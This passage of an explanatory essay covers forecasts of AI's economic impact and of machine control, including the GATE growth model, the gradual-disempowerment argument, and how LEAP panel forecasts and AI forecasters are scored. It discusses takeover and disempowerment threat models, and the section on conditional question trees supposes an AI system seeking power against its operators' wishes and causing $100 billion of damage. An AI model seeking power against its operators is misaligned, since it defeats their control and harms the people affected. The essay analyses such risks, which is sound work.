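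The split would have been different if the sample had included many people who think rapid progress would bring 30% growth, since they would find the speed of AI extremely important. The scenarios also combined mental work with robotics, so two people who both assumed "rapid" progress may have imagined different machines. The researchers think this effect was small because the written answers usually departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

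Tetlock's colleagues also surveyed a separate panel in February 2026. Its members thought rapid AI progress more likely than the participants in this survey did, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. News about AI's abilities seems to change economists' forecasts of AI without changing their forecasts of the economy much.

### A growth model with near-total automation

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI published *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that gives very different results. Like Ajeya Cotra's forecast, it starts from the idea that computing power determines what AI can do. Investment buys more computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of tasks. Copies of the AI then work as "digital workers", output rises, and part of that output pays for more computing power.

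Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), reports that even on conservative assumptions the world can afford enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that economic growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% a year requires automating 50% to 70% of them.

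Economists usually object that the tasks people still have to do will hold back the rest. A restaurant with one waiter, for example, gains little from a faster kitchen. In GATE, a number called ρ (rho) sets the strength of this bottleneck. It is always negative, and the lower it is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Epoch AI's default is −0.65.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose AI does a share *f* of all tasks so cheaply that they are no longer scarce, and everyone who did them moves to the remaining tasks. The economy's total labour, counting people and machines, can then rise to at most

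(1 − *f*)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

times its old level. If nobody can switch tasks, the exponent is 1/ρ instead.

| Tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, people switch | ρ = −0.65, nobody switches | ρ = −3, people switch | ρ = −3, nobody switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | about 350 | 35 | 22 | 2.2 |

When machines do 90% of tasks, the economy's labour could be twice or 350 times what it was, depending on two assumptions that nobody can yet measure well. Potlogea and Ho found that growth in the GATE model usually stayed very fast even with much stronger bottlenecks. One reason is that the model lets AI eventually do every task, and a bottleneck disappears when no task needs a person.

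Speed of adoption matters as much. A 2.5-fold rise in labour means growth of 20% a year if it takes five years and 2.3% a year if it takes forty. GATE assumes that companies use AI for a task as soon as it can do the task at an affordable cost, whereas economists in the survey gave slow adoption as their main reason for expecting modest growth. Two people could therefore agree on everything in the table above and still make growth forecasts as far apart as those of GATE and the economists.

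GATE also lets digital workers replace people in physical jobs without robots. But it leaves out the faster growth that would come from progress in technologies other than AI.

Some of the model's results are already implausible. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Five of the largest American technology companies had combined capital spending of about $450 billion that year. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations for the gap, including future regulation and investors who know something the model leaves out. When they added uncertainty for investors and accounted for benefits that companies cannot capture, the ideal investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure. When they also stopped workers from switching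 tasks, growth was 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

They conclude that people should not be nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen. That is reasonable, but the failed prediction about investment should lower confidence in the default dates more than their discussion suggests. If the returns were as large and as near as GATE implies, investors would be underinvesting by a factor of more than fifty.

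The model does not forecast leisure. Its designers left out the choice between consumption and free time, so the number of people available for work grows with the population. They also left out new kinds of work that might appear as old ones disappear.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that takeover probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, have also made the best-known case for slow economic change. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, innovation in products built on it, and the diffusion of those products through society. In an example from the law-review site Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt it widely is diffusion.

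This view is compatible with very fast progress in AI models. Even when a model scores well on tests, a hospital or law firm still needs a product that fits its records, staff and legal duties. It must also decide who is liable for mistakes, and it may have to reorganise its work before the product saves any money. If inventing a model takes one year, building the product three years and spreading it through an industry thirty, then inventing the model in a day shortens the whole process from 34 years to about 33.

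Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep working, though the work would change a great deal. According to a critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they think people and organisations will stay in control, and controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. On this view, a lawyer in 2050 would spend less time writing contracts and more time deciding what the machine should write and checking the result.

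The companion essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns readers against changing their minds because of a single model, even though many people had moved towards the normal-technology view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, the theorems AI proved in 2026 do not refute that view. Evidence for or against it has to come from adoption. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues estimated that generative AI would assist 10% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and 24% if progress was rapid. A share well above 24% before 2030 would mean that AI was spreading faster than economists expected even with extremely capable machines.

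The weakest part of the argument is the lasting need for human control. A machine good enough to write contracts may be good enough to check them. AI might also shorten the slow stages by building the products and reorganising the work, and a new company with hardly any staff would not have to wait for old firms to adapt. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary jobs to last ten or twenty years after machines can do them, but a much weaker reason to expect them to last for good.

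### Where saved hours go

If AI lets workers finish a day's work by lunchtime, their employer can give them the afternoon off, ask for twice as much work, or employ half as many people, and only the first option produces leisure.

Early evidence on employment is mixed. Karger and colleagues report that the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their updated estimate in August 2026 was 19%. Wages in those occupations rose, which is consistent with companies hiring fewer beginners and relying more on experienced staff. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not closely linked to whether an employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another study found that the mix of American occupations was broadly stable. If AI caused the fall, companies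 have used the time it saved to hire fewer young people rather than to shorten the working week.

Economists expected output per hour to grow by 2% to 2.5% a year up to 2050, or by 3.2% to 4% with rapid progress. By Andreescu and colleagues' estimate, working hours have historically fallen 0.15% for each 1% rise in productivity. At that rate, a 38.5-hour week would shrink to roughly 35 hours by 2050, or 34 with rapid progress. A fifteen-hour week would require output per hour to rise more than 500-fold.

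At 30% growth a year, similar to what GATE projects near full automation, that would take about 24 years. Musk's date is therefore plausible only if growth is nearly explosive or people break with past habits, as Keynes wrongly expected them to.

The historical rate may not apply if people's labour loses its value. In the simplified calculation above, wages rise as long as some tasks need people, because their work limits output. Once machines can do every task, people compete with digital workers and can earn no more than a digital worker costs to run. Working hours could then fall to zero without anyone choosing leisure. Whether that is pleasant depends on where people's income comes from.

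### Income without influence

Musk's forecast of a universal high income and some forecasts of machine control assume that companies and governments will no longer need people's labour. If that happens, people may live well on what they own or receive, or they may lose their influence because nobody depends on them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue for the second outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion or on machines plotting against people. They observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human interests, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers, who earn most of their money by working, account for about 70% of spending.

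AI could remove that dependence step by step. Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to machines, as in Vinge's argument. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and one with automated police and soldiers doesn't have to worry that they will refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their people. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food because machines outbid them.

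This is a serious problem for a universal income. The income may be affordable. In the rapid scenario, American output would reach about $55 trillion in 2050, and a fifth of that would give each of today's 270 million adults about $40,000 a year. But people who live on such payments would depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution solves the economic problem only if the government keeps acting in people's interests, and it weakens one of the government's reasons to do so.

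Oil states are only a partial precedent. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil and has remained one, though it also taxes its citizens heavily. Government income that does not depend on citizens may do the most damage where institutions are already weak.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more basic objection, that people would still have the money to decide what companies produce and which films and books succeed. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If machines do earn wages, governments can tax them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control. The essay's author guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its developers want, is ten times less likely than either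 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

That objection is a strong reply to the claim that all people will lose control, but it leaves most people in much the same position. Economists expected the richest 10% of households to hold 80% of American wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The average household in that group would then own 36 times as much as the average household outside it, up from 22 times in 2023. A few people could live on what they own, while the rest would need transfers. In the same survey, 37% of economists supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month and 38% opposed it. The typical economist gave it less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026.

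Matthew Barnett, a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. Replying to Kulveit's (2025) forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment*, he pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. The comparison fits relative disempowerment fairly well but absolute disempowerment badly, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food, land and legal protection as they did.

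The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out resistance. They assume that each loss of influence causes further losses, but people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He cites the historian Alex Roland's remark that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the machines arrive, as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. If so, forecasts that work will disappear may provoke strikes, bans or new laws that prove them wrong.

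The history of working hours partly supports him, since hours fell most when trade unions were strongest. But strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where automation leads, workers can bargain for ownership or guaranteed incomes while companies still need them, but their position will weaken the longer they wait.

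## Scoring a forecast before its final date

Nobody will know before the 2040s whether Musk was right that work would become optional, and most forecasts of machine control have later dates or none. Readers can judge such forecasts now by checking how accurate the same forecasters are on questions that come due sooner, and whether their answers are consistent with one another. The largest attempt to collect such answers is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run through 2028.

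### The same people every month

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The project also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each monthly survey has five or six questions and takes the typical expert about 44 minutes. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accuracy.

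About 28% of the experts who took part had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Giving more weight to the underrepresented groups hardly changed the results. The reweighting corrects for the low share of lab employees, but not for any differences between the lab employees who took part and those who didn't.

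A repeated panel lets researchers follow individuals and see who changes their mind in response to evidence, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out. This is an advantage over AI Impacts' surveys, which draw a new sample each time.

LEAP asked in its first and eighth surveys, about nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Respondents answered on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took both surveys.

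| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts most and ended close to where the experts had begun. But the averages hide large changes in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. If news about AI had caused most of these large changes, more of them should have gone the same way. Some people probably just answered a vague question differently on a different day. The eighth survey closed on 11 May 2026, four months before AI solved a Millennium problem, so it can't show how the panel reacted to that.

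### When the panel decides what happened

Anyone can look up the answers to some LEAP questions, such as how much of America's electricity AI uses. For others, the institute will ask the panel to vote. In the eighth survey, the institute asked when, if ever, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI roughly as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

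The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median date, but those views imply only a 40% chance (80% × 50%) of a majority by 2050. Experts gave a 75% chance of it happening by 2065 if it happens at all, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

A vote gives a vague question a definite answer, as naming a judge does, but the panel of voters may change. The number of experts completing the survey fell 23% between the first round and the second, and if sceptics are more likely to leave, the remaining panel may declare AGI sooner. The institute also has to reassemble the panel for any vote due after the panel's planned end in 2028.

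The institute also misreported a forecast about votes. It gave panellists three scenarios for 2030, much like the slow, moderate and rapid ones that Karger and colleagues gave to economists. It asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this expected share of votes as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress.

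*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two people with very different beliefs can both expect 23% of the votes to go to "rapid". Another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, had spotted the problem earlier.

| | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 30% |
| Share of the panel voting "rapid" if it is | 80% | 70% |
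| Share of the panel voting "rapid" if it is not | 17% | 3% |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% |

Clara's expected share is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17%, and Dan's is 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 3%. Both come to about 23%, so their survey answers would be the same even though Dan thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Clara does.

23% is the best answer only because the institute scores this question by squared error, which rewards reporting the average of the possible shares. If it used absolute error, Clara should answer 17% and Dan 3%, the share each thinks more likely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can now tell which question the 23% is an answer to.

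By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its report. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute still defended asking about votes, because it can score those answers but not a private belief about whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger added that even a panellist who will always call progress rapid can usefully predict what the others will say. titotal suggested asking for the belief and the vote separately, which would meet both needs but lengthen the survey.

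### Grading the near-term answers

Results have begun to come in for LEAP's questions about the next few years. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The questions included one about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and one about METR's time horizon. The table adds the panel's published medians to Todd's figures.

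| Question | Forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Public 50%, experts 75%, Todd 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

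The best score can only rise, so the public's and the experts' median forecasts for 2030 are already certain to be too low. The 23% of experts and 6% of the public who expected a score of at least 90% by then were right. Todd did better than most, but his short-run forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 was also far too low.

The weakest part of the comparison is Todd's conclusion that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. The leaders did not answer the panel's questions, so Todd had to judge them by their public remarks, and the result depends on which remarks one picks. In December 2024, for example, Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

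The results are much weaker evidence about 2040. FrontierMath, revenue and time horizons all rose because the same models improved, so forecasting all three well is closer to one success than to three. The groups hardly differed in their forecasts for the economy, which matters more for a leisure forecast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on output and employment by now.

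Todd's forecasts were too low partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of them fell between the two possibilities. People who expected the trend to continue did better. But someone who expects it to continue until 2040 and someone who expects it to stop in 2028 would have made the same forecasts for 2026, so the results don't favor either view. The 2022 tournament also showed no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100.

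According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialists disagree about how to treat the forecasters' errors. Some see one large correlated miss between 2022 and 2026 and expect accuracy to return to normal. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts a little, works badly for AI. If they are right, experience in ordinary forecasting could be a handicap in forecasting AI.

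### Conditional question trees

Forecasters can look for questions that come due early and bear most on the distant event. They write down their probability for the distant event, then what that probability would be if an earlier event, called the indicator, happened and if it did not.

Suppose a forecaster gives machines a 10% chance of taking control by 2070, and gives each of two possible indicators a 30% chance of occurring by 2030. One is that an AI system seeking power against its operators' wishes causes $100 billion of damage. The other is that a company sells a humanoid robot for less than $10,000.

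| Indicator | If it happens | If it does not | Expected squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of damage | 24% | 4% | 0.0084 |
| Cheap robot | 11% | 9.6% | 0.00004 |

In both rows, the two new probabilities average out to 10% when weighted by 0.3 and 0.7, as they must if the forecaster is consistent. The expected squared shift measures how far the answer is likely to move the forecast. For the damage it is

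0.3 × (0.24 − 0.10)² + 0.7 × (0.04 − 0.10)² = 0.0084,

and for the robot it is

0.3 × (0.11 − 0.10)² + 0.7 × (0.096 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.00004.

The question about damage is therefore about 200 times as informative as the robot question, though both are equally easy to check in 2030. The expected squared shift also equals the expected improvement in the forecaster's Brier score for 2070 from learning the answer. The damage question lowers the expected score from 0.09 to 0.0816, while the robot question barely changes it.

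Forecasters can add questions to each branch to form a tree. On the branch where the damage happens, they might ask whether the main AI powers will agree on binding controls by 2035. With an even chance of an agreement, the 24% might become 8% if they agree and 40% if they don't. A forecaster could then move from 10% to 40% by 2035, for reasons stated years in advance.

In 2030 anyone can score the 30%, but not the 24% or the 4%, because those are forecasts about 2070. The numbers in the table also come from the forecaster, who might be wrong about how much the damage should change the forecast. Committing to 24% in advance is still useful, because a forecaster who sees the damage happen and stays at 10% has to explain why.

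*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a later survey in which LEAP asked for the chance of various disasters under particular scenarios of AI progress. Readers can easily mistake such answers for claims about what the scenarios would cause. For example, the chance of machine control by 2070 might be higher in worlds where governments ban advanced AI in 2030, because only a frightening accident would lead them to do so. The ban could still reduce the danger. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute is studying the difference between these forecasts and causal effects in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can test a decision's effect there by reloading a saved game, changing that decision and playing on many times, which isn't possible with real events.

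### Predicting another group's forecast

Organisers who cannot wait for the outcome can instead pay people for predicting what another group of good forecasters will say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They hope that the easiest way to guess what careful people will conclude is to think carefully about the question oneself.

In a 2021 experiment on questions whose answers later became known, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues found that people paid in this way were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than people paid for neither. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it works on questions where everyone may share the same mistake, because predicting that mistake would earn the reward.

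A 2026 forecast about mathematics shows how much scoring against other forecasters can reward copying them. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year. Scored against that 5%, a forecaster who believed the chance was 60% and said so would have received a penalty of 0.30 (0.55²), while anyone who copied the others would have received none. After OpenAI announced its solution in September, scoring against the actual outcome would have given the honest forecaster a penalty of 0.16 and the copiers 0.90.

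The 2022 tournament, which used this method, also collected participants' own forecasts, so a forecaster who knowingly disagreed with the crowd could say so. Readers can at least compare these forecasts with the predictions.

### Checking that answers fit together

Forecasts can be checked for consistency without an outcome or another group of forecasters. The chances that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%, and an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2040 than by 2050. Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models whose forecasts passed more such checks also tended to have better Brier scores once the answers were known.

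The time-horizon forecasts in LEAP's eighth survey do badly on such a check. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours around September 2027. Yet the median expert did not expect an even chance of an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which would require the doubling time to jump to about three years. The public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours only in 2037, which implies a doubling time of about seven years between those dates.

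The panellists may have expected progress to slow sharply, but they more likely answered the two questions separately. The check can reveal a problem but not which answer to change. Here the near-term answers were too low as well, since the horizon had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Consistent forecasts can also all be wrong. Someone who is sure that AI will never matter can give tiny, consistent probabilities to all of its effects. Forecasters who use the same model to answer all their questions will pass most consistency checks even if one of its inputs is badly wrong, as Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was. An organiser who rewards consistency also gives people a reason to change a correct answer to match their mistaken ones.

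### AI forecasters

AI systems can now answer forecasting questions far more cheaply than people. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch offers an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. A human panel would not fill in all 1,024 branches of a tree with ten yes-or-no indicators, but an AI system could.

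In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. In a LEAP survey published that February, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat that benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner alone, says it took less than 150 hours.

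Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the July result in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, and the institute has to adjust them statistically for newer questions. This is a fair objection to ForecastBench, but Metaculus avoids most of it by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the ten best AI systems. Metaculus (2026) found that the human team led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the summer gap at 0.26, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

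About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested 527 forecasters and found that none, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price they were shown. A system can therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, which is easier than forecasting alone. Most questions about 2040 have no comparable price.

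AI forecasters seem weaker on the kinds of question that matter for distant forecasts. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and specialists still thought them worse than superforecasters at conditional questions. They also tend to underestimate AI, as people do. Leading AI forecasters, as well as people, gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. Telling an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress does not help, because it then raises its estimates on everything to do with AI without working out what would follow.

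The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and predicting little change usually works well over that period. Metaculus's standard instructions to its own AI systems include the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Suppose an arrangement such as the forty-hour week has a 2% chance of ending in any four months. A forecaster who always predicts that it will survive has a 98% chance of being right in each contest. But fourteen years contain 42 such periods, and the chance that it ends in one of them is 1 − 0.98⁴² ≈ 57%, so a forecast that it will last until 2040 would be wrong more often than not.

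Developers can test AI over longer periods by using questions about past events, a method that doesn't work for human forecasters because they can't forget what happened. They give the system a snapshot of the information available at the time, ask for a forecast and compare it with the outcome, and they can repeat this as often as they like. However, the system may already know the answer, either because it learned about the event in training or because a search returns an article written later. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites a test in which models told to pretend they did not know the outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know. For this reason, Metaculus doubts several earlier claims that AI had reached parity with human forecasters.

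A model can't have been trained on the answers to questions that are still open, but researchers have to wait for those answers. To test forecasts over decades without waiting, they would need a model trained without any information about those decades. Someone could train one only on text from before 1930 and ask it how long people would work a century later. But it would have far less text to learn from than today's systems, and the people choosing its questions would already know which changes turned out to matter.
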